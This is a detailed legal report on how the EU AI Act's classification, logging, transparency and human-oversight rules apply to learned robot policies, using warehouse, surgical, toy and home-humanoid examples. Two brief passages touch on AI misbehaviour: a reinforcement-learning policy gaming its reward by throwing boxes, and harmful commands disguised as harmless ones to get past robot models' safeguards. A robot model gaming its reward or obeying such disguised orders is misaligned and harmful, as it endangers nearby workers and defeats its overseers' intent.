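# Transparency, Logging and Human Oversight of High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act, and Their Application to Robots

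## The AI Act and robots that learn: the background

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Apart from its outright bans, its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" AI systems. Such a system must record its own operation (Article 12), the people who use it must be able to understand it (Article 13), and people must be able to oversee, override and stop it (Article 14). All of these duties are harder to meet for robots. A robot arm can break a wrist in a fraction of a second, and if a model trained on data controls its movements, nobody can find out what it will do next by reading a program.

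Machinery law will apply these duties to most robots. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026, removed machinery from the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The European Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2028. For AI systems still directly under the Act, the first high-risk requirements apply from December 2027.

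### Risk tiers and roles

*Article 3*, on the European Commission's site, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". A trained model that moves a robot arm fits that wording. The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk.

The top tier consists of prohibited practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. A warehouse robot that scanned workers' faces for signs of anger would be banned unless it did so for medical or safety reasons. The next tier covers high-risk systems, which qualify either through the regulated product they belong to or through a use listed in the Act. The Commission's examples include AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery, software that sorts job applications, and credit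 scoring. Providers of these systems must manage risks, govern their training data, keep logs, write instructions and make human oversight possible.

A further tier covers chatbots, deepfakes and similar systems, whose makers or users must disclose that a machine is talking or that content is artificial. This tier is usually called "transparency risk", which can cause confusion with Article 13, which is about explaining how a system works. All other AI systems carry no duties under the risk tiers. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* give an estimate, from the time of the original proposal, that about 85% of AI systems would fall into this last group.

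Most of the obligations for high-risk AI systems fall on the provider. A provider is the company, public body or person that builds an AI system, or commissions another firm to build it, and then supplies it to others or brings it into use under its own name. A deployer is the organisation or person using the system under their own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A company that builds and sells a warehouse robot is a provider, and the logistics firm that runs it is a deployer. The provider has training data and test results that the deployer lacks, but the deployer knows things about the warehouse that the provider does not, such as where night-shift workers take short cuts through the aisles.

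It can be unclear which company is the provider. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the definitions, notes that the phrase "has an AI system developed" leaves open how much control over outsourced development makes a company a provider. The question comes up routinely in robotics, because often one firm trains the model and another builds the robot. Google, for example, makes the software and works with robot builders such as Apptronik and Boston Dynamics, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. The Commission treats a model as a component that becomes an AI system only when further parts are added, which suggests that the provider is the company that sells the complete robot under its own name. Being based outside the EU does not exempt that company, because Article 2, as given in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital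 Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers in third countries that place systems on the EU market. Under Article 25, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a deployer that puts its own brand on a high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations.

In this report, "operator" means the person who works with or runs the robot, as it does on a factory floor. The Act uses the word differently, as a collective term for providers, product manufacturers, deployers, importers and other businesses in the supply chain. The overseer is the person the deployer assigns to human oversight, who may also be the operator.

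### How EU product law works

The Act uses the same method as older product safety laws. The European Ombudsman explains that since 1985, such EU legislation has set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The central example for robots is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive from January 2027. One of its essential requirements covers the safety and reliability of control systems. It specifies the result and lets the manufacturer choose the sensors and circuits.

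European standards bodies fill this gap by drafting harmonised standards at the Commission's request. The Commission publishes a reference to each accepted standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a product built to the standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, which is called the presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the product must show that it falls short. A maker may prove conformity without following the standard, but must then build the whole argument itself.

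The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have since published only one harmonised AI standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The others were still in development, including those for logging and human oversight.

Conformity assessment is the check that a product meets the requirements, and for many machines the maker carries it out alone. Under Article 25 of the Machinery Regulation, the procedure depends on a list of machine categories. Makers assess unlisted machines internally. They may do the same for categories in Part B of the list if they followed harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications for every relevant requirement. Part A covers machines with a serious inherent risk and some added difficulty, such as missing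 standards or uncertain methods of risk assessment. Assessment of these machines must involve a notified body, which is an independent testing or certification organisation that a member state has approved for the task. The notified body may examine a specimen of the design, audit the maker's quality system, or inspect each machine individually.

The maker then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the product's compliance, and affixes the CE marking. The CE marking on a robot is therefore the maker's own statement that the robot complies. If a notified body took part in these procedures, its identification number follows the marking. The AI Act also uses conformity assessment, notified bodies and CE marking for high-risk AI systems.

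Responsibility can also pass to the buyer. Suppose a logistics firm retrains its robot in a way the manufacturer did not plan, and the change creates a hazard that requires new guards or protective devices. The firm then counts as the manufacturer under Article 18 of the Machinery Regulation and must carry out a new assessment of the robot.

### How a robot learns its movements

Product law of this kind grew up around machines whose designs an expert could inspect. In a conventional industrial robot the behaviour sits in a program: go to this point, close the gripper, stop if the gate opens. A learned policy is a trained model that turns a robot's sensor readings, and sometimes an instruction in words, into movements. In symbols,

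a = π(o, ℓ; θ)

where o is the observation (camera images, joint angles), ℓ the instruction, and a the resulting action, for instance a displacement of the gripper by a few millimetres. The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenVLA, a freely available robot model, has about seven billion of them.

Imitation learning sets these numbers from examples. People steer a robot through a task many times, often by remote control, and record each attempt. According to *LA4VLA* (2026), a paper on training methods, each recording contains the images, the sequence of actions, and an instruction that states the goal. A training program then adjusts θ until the policy's action comes close to the one the person took in the same situation. A known weakness of this method is that a small error can put the robot in a position that no demonstrator recorded, where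 its next action is less reliable, so errors can build on one another.

In reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward function that scores the policy's behavior. They let the policy make many attempts, usually in simulation, and adjust its parameters θ to raise the expected total reward. The weakness of this method is that the reward function may leave out something the engineers care about, so a policy rewarded only for boxes moved per hour may learn to throw them.

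Vision-language-action models (VLAs) apply this training to large models that handle both images and text, so a person can tell the robot what to do in ordinary words. *VLAMotor* (2026), a paper on testing and improving such models, divides them into two designs. A monolithic VLA takes in images, an instruction and the robot's state, and produces actions directly. A hierarchical VLA uses a planning model to break a task into basic steps and a second component to turn each step into movement. The difference matters for oversight because a person can at least read a plan written in words.

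The Machinery Regulation defines source code as software in a programming language, "unambiguous and understandable to humans", and lets national authorities demand the source code or programming logic where they need it to check compliance. This is very useful for inspecting a conventional robot. For a learned policy, however, the source code describes only how the computer calculates with the parameters, and the parameters determine how the robot moves. An inspector who read every line would still not know when the robot will drop a box, nor would the operator or the engineers who trained the policy. Researchers have methods for examining what a network has learned, but none that shows how it will behave in every situation. Makers learn how a policy behaves mostly by testing it.

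Trials reveal patterns that would be hard to guess from the code. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presented a Google DeepMind model that controls a humanoid "from feet to fingertips". Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* collected the company's success rates. The robot picked objects up from a shelf in 76.3% of attempts and from the floor in 45.7%. With a more dexterous pair of hands, it succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb and 36% of attempts to screw one in.

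Progress since then has been quick. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a successor that Google DeepMind called its most capable vision-language-action model. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), reported that success rates across more than 200 real tasks rose by 30% to 100% over the earlier baseline, depending on the type of task. It also described a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, where an Apollo 2 humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed, with 96% success. A separate model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The 96% figure is hard to compare with a human worker's because Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts or the pace of the line, but the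 trial shows that learned policies have reached real factories.

### The control stack, and a robot in a warehouse

A success rate of 96% may be tolerable for sorting brackets but would be far too low for keeping an arm away from a person's head. Under ISO 13849-1, the main standard for safety-related control systems, a common target for industrial robots is less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Robot builders therefore do not rely on the learned policy for safety and usually arrange the controls in layers.

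The learned policy is the top layer and issues movement targets, typically several times a second or more. Below it, motion control turns these targets into motor commands hundreds or thousands of times a second and keeps the joints within their limits. The safety controller is separate from both, and is usually a conventional control system with a program short enough for engineers to check in full. It is wired to emergency-stop buttons, laser scanners and similar devices, and it limits or stops the robot whatever the learned policy commands.

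AI developers also build caution into the models. Google DeepMind's robot models can detect a person entering the work area and are designed to stop, but the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Models that take orders in words also face a risk that conventional safety controllers don't, because someone may phrase a harmful order as a harmless one. In Google DeepMind's test of such disguised requests, its general model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5%, compared with 82% for an earlier robotics model, 凤凰网 reported.

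An imaginary warehouse robot serves as an example. It has a wheeled base with one arm, and it drives between shelves, picks boxes and sets them on a conveyor. A learned policy, trained by imitation, controls the picking. A separate machine-learning model, the person detector, processes camera images and signals the safety controller when someone comes too close. The safety controller then triggers a protective stop, an automatic halt from which the robot can resume once the area is clear. A person can also stop the robot by pressing a red emergency-stop button, which works through ordinary wiring.

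The person detector complicates the division into layers, because the conventional safety controller relies on its signal for this stop, and the detector is a model as hard to interpret as the picking policy. If the training images contained few people crouching behind pallets, the detector may miss one, and the robot will not stop. The two models also differ in law. Because the detector is meant to protect people, it may count as a "safety component", meaning a component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers health, safety or property. The picking policy is meant to move boxes, and much of the classification of robots depends on this difference in purpose. Switching the robot off can also be dangerous, since the arm may go limp while holding a heavy box overhead. The robot's safe state, a condition in which it poses no unacceptable risk, may therefore mean holding the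 box with the power on.

Transparency, logging and oversight work only together on such a robot. Suppose the overseer sees the arm swing towards a colleague who is kneeling to cut open a carton. An overseer who has read in the instructions that the detector often misses kneeling people knows to press the stop button at once. Without that warning, the overseer would reasonably expect the robot to stop by itself. Afterwards, investigators can establish only from a log whether the detector missed the colleague or the stop signal came too late, and the log is of little use unless someone can interpret its entries. The provider needs those records, including a record of every time a person stepped in, to learn that the detector often misses kneeling people and to add the warning to the instructions.

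## When a robot counts as high-risk

The AI Act classifies AI systems, not whole robots. The warehouse robot contains at least two AI systems, the person detector and the picking policy, and one can be high-risk while the other is not. Article 6 gives two routes to high-risk status. The product route, in Article 6(1), covers AI systems that qualify through a regulated product such as a machine, a toy or a medical device. The use route, in Article 6(2), covers AI systems whose providers intend them for a use listed in Annex III, such as managing workers.

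In July 2026, the European Union took machines out of the Act's directly applicable rules but kept Article 6(1), the product route, in force for them. The requirements that the Commission must add to machinery law will cover only the AI systems that Article 6(1) classifies as high-risk. A robot maker will therefore need the AI Act to determine whether the AI requirements apply, and the Machinery Regulation to find out what they are.

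The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, give the fullest official reading of Article 6. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year, but it had not appeared by early December. National authorities will probably start from the Commission's reading, so a maker who departs from it needs good written reasons.

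### What makes an AI system a safety component

An AI system is high-risk under the product route if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a safety component of a product covered by a law listed in the Act's Annex I, or be such a product itself, as some separately sold safety software is. Second, that law must require a third-party conformity assessment of the product, usually by a notified body.

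The July amendment rewrote the definition of a safety component in Article 3(14). A component qualifies if it has a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. Under the new wording, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such dangers.

The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material, so providers have a good deal of control over this half of the definition. The European Commission's example for machinery is a vision system that detects people in a robot cell, the enclosed area where an industrial robot works, and stops or slows the robot to prevent injury. Software that predicts wear in safety-related parts or supervises another safety system also counts. In the warehouse robot, a model that predicts when the arm's brakes will wear out would fulfil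 a safety function, but one that predicts when the label scanner needs cleaning would not.

Article 6(1a), which is also new, excludes AI systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) limits this exclusion by treating any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety as a safety component, whatever its purpose. A warehouse robot's route planner is therefore excluded if the worst it could do is choose a longer route, but not if it could send the robot down a staircase.

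This failure test depends more on the system's architecture and an analysis of how it can fail than on what the provider writes. The European Commission counts missed detections, false alarms, late outputs and gradual drift as failures, and asks whether they would put someone at risk in the particular product, not just in theory. In one of its examples, AI that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy is still a safety component if the appliance's design means that a fault could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. Another example is AI that aims a crop sprayer, because it might spray a bystander.

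The two texts differ slightly. The Commission wrote in May of failures that "could" endanger people, while the legislators wrote "would" in Article 6(1b). The provider of a borderline system may well rely on that difference.

The Machinery Regulation defines a safety component more narrowly than the AI Act, covering only components that a company places on the market separately. In the Commission's view, Article 6 uses only the AI Act's definition. The narrower definition still affects whether a robot counts as high-risk, because it helps determine which products are on the list used to decide the other condition.

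### When the law requires a third-party check

For machinery, the third-party condition depends on the categories in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation (the machinery list). Products in Part A of the list always need assessment by a notified body, while unlisted products never do. Makers of Part B products may assess them themselves only if they fully apply suitable harmonised standards. The *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) of the Machinery Expert Group, which advises the Commission, confirm this rule. It is not obvious that the law "requires" a third-party assessment for Part B products, since makers can avoid one by following standards.

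The European Commission thinks that AI in a product can be high-risk even if the maker has the option of self-assessment. It argues that the standards are a form of outside scrutiny, which the legislators imposed because the product is risky, and that a maker should not be able to change an AI system's risk class by choosing a different procedure. It also cites a recital of the new Toy Safety Regulation, which states this rule explicitly for toys. The July amendment is compatible with this view. Under the amended Article 43(3), high-risk AI in a product does not by itself oblige the maker to use a notified body. That rule would have little point if products with a self-assessment option could never contain high-risk AI.

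The literal wording of Article 6(1) supports the opposite of the Commission's reading, and the recital on toys does not apply to machines. A maker is safer following the Commission's reading, but a court could reject it.

Under Article 6(1c), a third-party check counts only if it concerns health and safety, so a product that needs one solely because its radio might interfere with other equipment does not meet the condition.

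### The dispute over "self-evolving" systems

The machinery list includes circular saws, presses, vehicle lifts and chainsaws, but has no entry for robots. Most robots can be covered only because of how they use machine learning for safety, under two entries in Part A. The first is for safety components that use "machine learning approaches" to protect people and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". The second is for machinery with such systems built in, where the maker has not placed them on the market separately. In that case, the notified body checks only the built-in systems.

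The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The testing company Intertek (2025) notes that the vast majority of AI systems in use have fixed parameters. Engineers train the model and freeze it before installing it, so it does not learn in use. Part A covers almost every safety system based on machine learning if "self-evolving" includes these frozen models, but almost no safety system on today's robots if the term includes only systems that keep learning in use.

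The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving", since a frozen model does not evolve. It also fits the rest of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which requires makers to assess hazards that could arise during a machine's life as "an intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour. A frozen model has no such evolution to assess. The term would also be redundant if every trained model were self-evolving, since the legislators could have written only "machine learning approaches".

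Testing companies have argued for broader readings. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* focuses on a system's capabilities rather than on when it learned, and concludes that even a pre-trained model may qualify if it adapts its behaviour during operation. An example would be a detector with fixed parameters that adjusts its sensitivity as warehouse lighting changes. Nemko's *EU Machinery Regulation* goes further, stating that any machine in which AI performs a safety function needs a notified body. Both companies sell testing and certification, and a broad reading would bring them customers.

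There are still arguments for their position. Missing standards and uncertain risk assessment are among the reasons for putting a product in Part A, and both can apply to a person detector that does not learn in use. The Regulation's recitals cite a Commission report that found gaps in how the old machinery law treated artificial intelligence, and not only for systems that learn in use. The word "partially" also suggests that the legislators did not want a strict test.

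The narrow reading fits the wording better, but the broad one probably serves the list's purpose better. Neither clearly settles the common case where a maker collects data from its robots, retrains the detector every month and sends out a new version. On the narrow reading, the answer should depend on who makes the change. A system is evolving by itself if each robot adjusts its own parameters overnight, but not if engineers retrain, test and release each version.

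Official guidance has not yet settled the point. The Commission does not define the term in its draft guidelines on Article 6. Its guide to the Machinery Regulation is due in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions. The draft chapters available so far, dated 18 October, explain selected design requirements but not the machinery list. Makers who need an answer sooner can consult the notified bodies, whose common recommendation on the two Part A entries is sheet 00.513 in the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026).

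### The warehouse robot

The person detector is clearly a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent injury and it closely matches the Commission's robot-cell example. But it is high-risk under this test only if the law also requires a third-party check. Whether it does depends on how the detector reaches the market and on the meaning of "self-evolving".

| | Detector is self-evolving | Detector is not self-evolving |
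|---|---|---|
| A supplier sells it separately | Part A: notified body required, so high-risk | Part B, as a protective device that detects people: high-risk on the Commission's reading |
| The robot maker builds it in and does not sell it separately | Part A: notified body required for the detector, so high-risk | Robot not on the list: the maker assesses it alone, so apparently not high-risk |

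In the bottom right-hand case, a frozen detector that the robot maker develops in-house would oddly not be high-risk, while an identical detector from a supplier would be. This difference follows from the text. Part B lists protective devices that detect people, but the Machinery Regulation treats a safety component as a product in its own right only if a company places it on the market independently. Part A has a separate entry for built-in systems, but Part B has no equivalent for person detectors. The dispute over "self-evolving" therefore matters most to makers who develop their own detectors. The broad reading would remove the difference, because all four detectors would fall under Part A.

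The supplier of a separate, frozen detector can assess it without a notified body only if a cited harmonised standard covers every relevant requirement. But in April 2026 the Commission was still preparing its first decision to cite standards under the Machinery Regulation, according to the Machinery Expert Group's minutes.

The European Commission applies Article 6(1) to software updates, add-ons and remote services as well as to AI in the product from the start, so a maker cannot avoid classification by delivering the detector later.

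The picking policy is harder to classify. Its purpose is to automate moving boxes, so it has no safety function. But it controls a powerful arm, and if it swings the arm towards a kneeling worker or drops a heavy box, someone may be hurt. Article 6(1b) would then make it a safety component despite its purpose.

The maker's best reply is that a faulty policy would only spoil the work. The maker can argue this if the safety controller limits the arm's speed and force and keeps the arm out of any area where a person is present, whatever the policy commands. The argument is good for collisions if the limits are reliable, but weak for dropped boxes, because a box can slip from the gripper while the arm stays within its speed and force limits. It is also weak if the safety controller depends on the person detector and the detector misses people who kneel.

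Even if the policy is a safety component, it probably does not meet the third-party condition. Both machine-learning entries in Part A cover systems that ensure safety functions, and the policy ensures none, even if it keeps learning during use. Picking robots appear nowhere else on the list, so the maker assesses the robot without a third party. A learned policy that can injure people can therefore fall outside the high-risk class, although the robot must still meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements.

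Read literally, Article 6(1) could make the policy high-risk too if the robot has a built-in self-evolving detector. The article covers safety components of *products* that need a third-party assessment. The detector puts the robot on the Part A list of such products, and the policy is one of the robot's safety components. However, Part A lists such machinery "in respect only of those systems", which means that nobody outside the company has to check the policy. This narrower reading seems stronger because it ties the classification to the part that the legislators thought needed scrutiny. The Commission's draft does not address this question.

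How a provider markets a policy can also change its classification. Some robot models, such as Google DeepMind's, can detect people and stop. If the provider presents this as a convenience and relies on a separate safety system, the policy's intended purpose is still moving boxes. Preventing injury becomes part of that purpose if the provider advertises that the policy will keep workers safe. The policy then ensures a safety function and, on the broad reading of "self-evolving", falls under Part A.

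### Surgical robots and toy robots

A surgical robot may use the same kind of learned policy as the warehouse robot and still fall into a different class. Suppose the policy guides an instrument while a surgeon supervises. A wrong movement could injure the patient, so the policy is a safety component. Medical device law requires a notified body for all but the lowest-risk devices, so the robot also meets the third-party condition. The robot is therefore high-risk, which matches the European Commission's example of robot-assisted surgery. Medical devices stayed in Section A of the Act's Annex I, so the Act's requirements will apply directly to such a robot from August 2028.

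Some AI in the operating theatre is not high-risk. For example, software that sorts video recordings for teaching after the operation has no safety function, and its failure would not hurt the patient. A notified body must assess the whole robot, which meets one condition for high-risk status, but the software does not meet the other because it is not a safety component.

For toys, by contrast, the third-party condition is usually the easier one to meet, at least on the European Commission's reading. The Toys Safety Regulation allows makers to assess certain toys themselves only if they apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, and according to its recitals, using this option does not change the AI's classification.

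Whether a toy robot is high-risk therefore depends on whether its AI is a safety component. The Commission cites AI that recommends music in a connected toy as an example that is not. A small plastic robot that learns to dance might fall over but is unlikely to hurt anyone, whereas a steering fault in a robot that a child can ride could throw the child off.

Talking toys are harder to classify. The Commission counts harm to mental health as harm to health, and gives the example of psychological trauma that significantly affects a person's ability to carry out ordinary tasks. A toy robot whose language model frightened a child for an evening would not reach that level, but one that encouraged a child to self-harm might. Its AI would then be a safety component if the danger in that particular toy was more than theoretical.

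### Robots that assign work or read emotions

The use route classifies a robot by what it is used for, regardless of how dangerous it is as a machine. A physically harmless tablet on wheels can be high-risk on this route, while a powerful industrial arm may fall outside it. Annex III names eight areas, including employment, education, biometrics and law enforcement, and lists particular uses within each. The list is exhaustive, though the Commission can amend it.

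Suppose the warehouse operator's robots also assign work. Annex III, point 4(b), covers AI for managing people at work. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines treat task allocation "based on individual behaviour or personal traits" as high-risk. A robot that assigns shelf refilling to the next free worker uses neither behaviour nor traits, but one that sends the heaviest orders to the workers who have been quickest that week allocates tasks by individual behaviour. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* also lists tools that assess performance or monitor behaviour, which would include a robot that used its cameras to report slow workers to a manager.

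The European Commission explains that a system's classification depends only on its intended purpose and that human oversight is a duty that follows from being high-risk. Putting a supervisor in charge therefore does not change the classification. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a human assessment. The provider must be able to show that the system meets at least one of four such conditions. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. Ranking workers by their speed is profiling in the ordinary legal sense because it uses personal data to evaluate their performance at work.

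A provider might try to split the system into one program that measures the workers, another that ranks them and a third that sends the robots out. The Commission would assess the three together, because their combined output influences decisions about individuals. It would leave out functions that are truly separable and contribute nothing to the high-risk purpose, such as the picking policy. The robots can therefore carry both a high-risk system for managing workers and a picking policy that is not high-risk. The system that ranks workers would fall directly under the AI Act from December 2027, even though the robot is a machine.

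The classification of emotion recognition depends on whose emotions the robot reads. The Act bans the practice in workplaces and schools, and elsewhere it is generally high-risk under Annex III, point 1(c). For example, if a hotel's reception robot studies guests' faces and calls a manager when a guest looks angry, its emotion recognition is high-risk. But if the robot also assesses the moods of receptionists in view of the same camera, the hotel is using a banned practice. The provider would have to design the robot to read only guests' emotions and say so in the instructions.

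### A humanoid in the home

Unlike with factory robots, it is unclear whether a humanoid that tidies, cooks and carries laundry is legally a machine. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment covers them. The EU wrote this exclusion more with washing machines and vacuum cleaners in mind than walking robots, and the Regulation does not define "household appliance". A company could argue that a robot for household chores is an appliance, while an authority could respond that a general-purpose humanoid heavy enough to injure someone by falling over is a different kind of product.

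If the humanoid is an appliance with a wireless connection, it falls under the Radio Equipment Directive, which is listed in the Act's Annex I. Its AI could easily be a safety component, since a fault in the balance control might make the robot fall on a child. But the European Commission notes that makers can assess the safety of radio equipment themselves, without a notified body or having to follow harmonised standards, so the robot does not meet the third-party condition. An outside check required only for the robot's radio does not count towards that condition because Article 6(1c) excludes it. The law on low-voltage equipment is not in Annex I.

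The Commission expects most smart home appliances to stay outside the high-risk class because their failures cause inconvenience rather than injury. A home humanoid would also stay outside it, even though its failures could injure people, because no product law would require an independent check of its safety.

If the humanoid counts as machinery, the analysis is the same as for the warehouse robot. A self-evolving system that keeps the robot from striking people would put the robot in Part A and make that system high-risk. The Commission makes no exception for consumer products. If a home robot's maker builds in a frozen safety model, the classification again depends on what "self-evolving" means.

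The use route can apply to a home humanoid whichever product law covers it. Because a robot that follows spoken instructions has no fixed list of tasks, the company may be tempted to advertise it as able to do anything. The European Commission warns that if a provider presents an AI system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. For example, a company that shows its humanoid recognising sadness in a person's face and comforting them is advertising emotion recognition, which is high-risk in a home.

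Clear limits on a robot's use protect its provider when a buyer ignores them. Suppose a cleaning company buys the humanoid, which its maker sells strictly for housework, and sets it up to watch the cleaning staff and score their work. The company has changed the intended purpose to one listed in Annex III. Under Article 25(1), it becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system and takes on the duties that the maker would otherwise have had.

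## Which rules a high-risk robot must meet, and from when

The law that sets the requirements for a high-risk AI system in a robot depends on the route by which the system was classified as high-risk. For the product route, it also depends on the kind of product. The AI Act's requirements will therefore apply directly to the surgical robot's policy but not to the warehouse robot's person detector.

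### How machinery left the Act's direct rules

Annex I of the AI Act lists, in two sections, the product laws on which the product route is based. The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, alongside the relevant product law. Section B originally listed transport laws, including those on cars, aircraft, trains and farm tractors. The legislators exempted these products from most of the Act and relied on later rules in each sector's own law.

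Machinery was originally listed in Section A. On 7 May 2026, Parliament and Council negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt it, according to Hannover Messe's *EU Relaxes Key AI Requirements for the Mechanical Engineering Industry* (2026), a trade-fair news report. The amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B.

Under the new Article 2(2), only a few articles of the Act apply to AI systems that are high-risk because of a Section B product. Article 6(1), which classifies them as high-risk, still applies. The new Article 60a lets member states permit trials of these systems in real conditions, under a plan agreed between the provider and an authority. Articles 102 to 112 mostly amend other EU laws, but they also contain transitional rules and the Commission's duty to review the Act.

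The Act's articles on logging, transparency and human oversight do not apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. Its fines do not apply either, so member states will punish breaches with the penalties they set for machinery law. The Act's regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new AI under an authority's supervision, will open to high-risk AI in machinery only once machinery law contains the AI requirements.

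Article 2(2) restricts the Act only for high-risk systems, which has an odd effect on Article 4, the requirement that providers and deployers support their staff's AI literacy. Read literally, the Act requires the warehouse firm to provide this support for the picking policy, which is apparently not high-risk, but not for a high-risk person detector. A firm that trains its staff on the whole robot can ignore the difference.

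### Robots that stay under the Act

Article 2(2) limits how the Act applies only for systems classified under Article 6(1). A system that ranks workers by speed is high-risk under Annex III, so it stays under the full regime. Recital 42 of the amendment describes a limit on how the Act applies "to those machines", which could suggest that a robot leaves the Act altogether, but Article 2(2) is the binding text.

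A single AI system can qualify as high-risk by both routes. For example, the maker might extend the person detector so that the same model also reports which workers walk slowly. For Section A products, Article 43(3) then requires the provider to follow the conformity assessment procedure in the product law. The Act has no equivalent rule for Section B products. A provider could argue that Article 2(2) applies to every system classified under Article 6(1), whatever else it does, and so also removes the duties for AI used to manage workers.

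That argument would let a provider escape the employment rules by adding a safety function. The Commission could not fix this through machinery law, where it may add only health and safety requirements. The better reading is that each classification brings its own duties, though a cautious provider would keep the two functions in separate models.

Medical devices and toys also stay under the Act. The amendment lists codes for the bodies that assess high-risk AI, one for each of the eleven laws left in Section A, including the laws on medical devices and on diagnostic tests.

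The rules for surgical robots could still change. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B too, as part of a separate revision of medical device law. The July amendment gave the Commission only a narrower power, in Article 2(13). By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify the cases in which particular duties do not apply to Section A products because the product law already protects people at least as well. A surgical robot's provider might then not have to run a second risk-management process, for example, but the rest of the Act would still apply.

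### What the Commission must add to machinery law

The AI requirements for machines will go into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which contains its essential health and safety requirements and has nothing to do with the AI Act's Annex III. The Commission must add them through delegated acts, which are secondary laws that it adopts under a power in a regulation. They must reflect the "relevant requirements" of these parts of the AI Act:

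- Chapter III, Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15), on risk management, training data, technical documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- Article 17, on quality management
- Article 19, on keeping the logs
- Article 72, on monitoring a system after its sale
- Article 73, on reporting serious incidents

The Commission has some freedom in how closely it follows these articles. Its new rules for machinery must ensure that the Act's requirements "are reflected", at a level of protection "consistent" with the Act. This is firmer than its duty under the same amendment to take the requirements "into account" when it writes certain civil aviation rules, because for machinery it may not consider a relevant requirement and then leave it out. But it does not have to copy the text, and it could argue that some duties are not "relevant" to machines.

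The Commission is also limited to adding "health and safety requirements", whereas the Act protects fundamental rights as well. It can add rules on training data where bias causes injuries, for instance if a detector misses people with dark skin more often because few appear in its training images, but it may not be able to add a duty to look for bias that affects nobody's safety. The Commission must also find a way to put duties about running a company, such as quality management and incident reporting, into an annex about designing and building machines.

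No draft was public by early December 2026. Once the Commission notifies the Parliament and the Council of a delegated act, either can block it within two months or extend that period by another two. The Commission must therefore notify them by about 2 April 2028 to be sure the rules are in force on 2 August. Robot makers would need the text much earlier, because four months is very little time to redesign a detector, test it and book a notified body.

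The Parliament and the Council can reject the act but cannot amend it. If they rejected it, or if the Commission was late, machines would have no such AI requirements, because Article 2(2) exempts them from the AI Act's own requirements even if the replacement is not ready.

The rules must apply "by" 2 August 2028, so the Commission could choose an earlier date, but this would be awkward because Article 6(1), which determines which systems are covered, applies only from that day. Publishing the text early would help makers more than applying it early.

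### What the firm using the robot must do

The mandate leaves out Article 26, on deployers' duties, and Article 86, on the right to an explanation. Leaving out Article 86 changes nothing for machines, because that article applies only to decisions that are based on systems in the AI Act's Annex III and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The product route would never have given this right to a worker hit by a robot arm. Workers will still have it if they lose shifts because a robot's software ranked them as slow.

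The omission of Article 26 matters more. Under it, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also monitor the system, warn the provider of risks, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Before using a high-risk system at work, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives. If machinery had stayed in Section A, the warehouse firm would have had all these duties for a high-risk person detector from August 2028.

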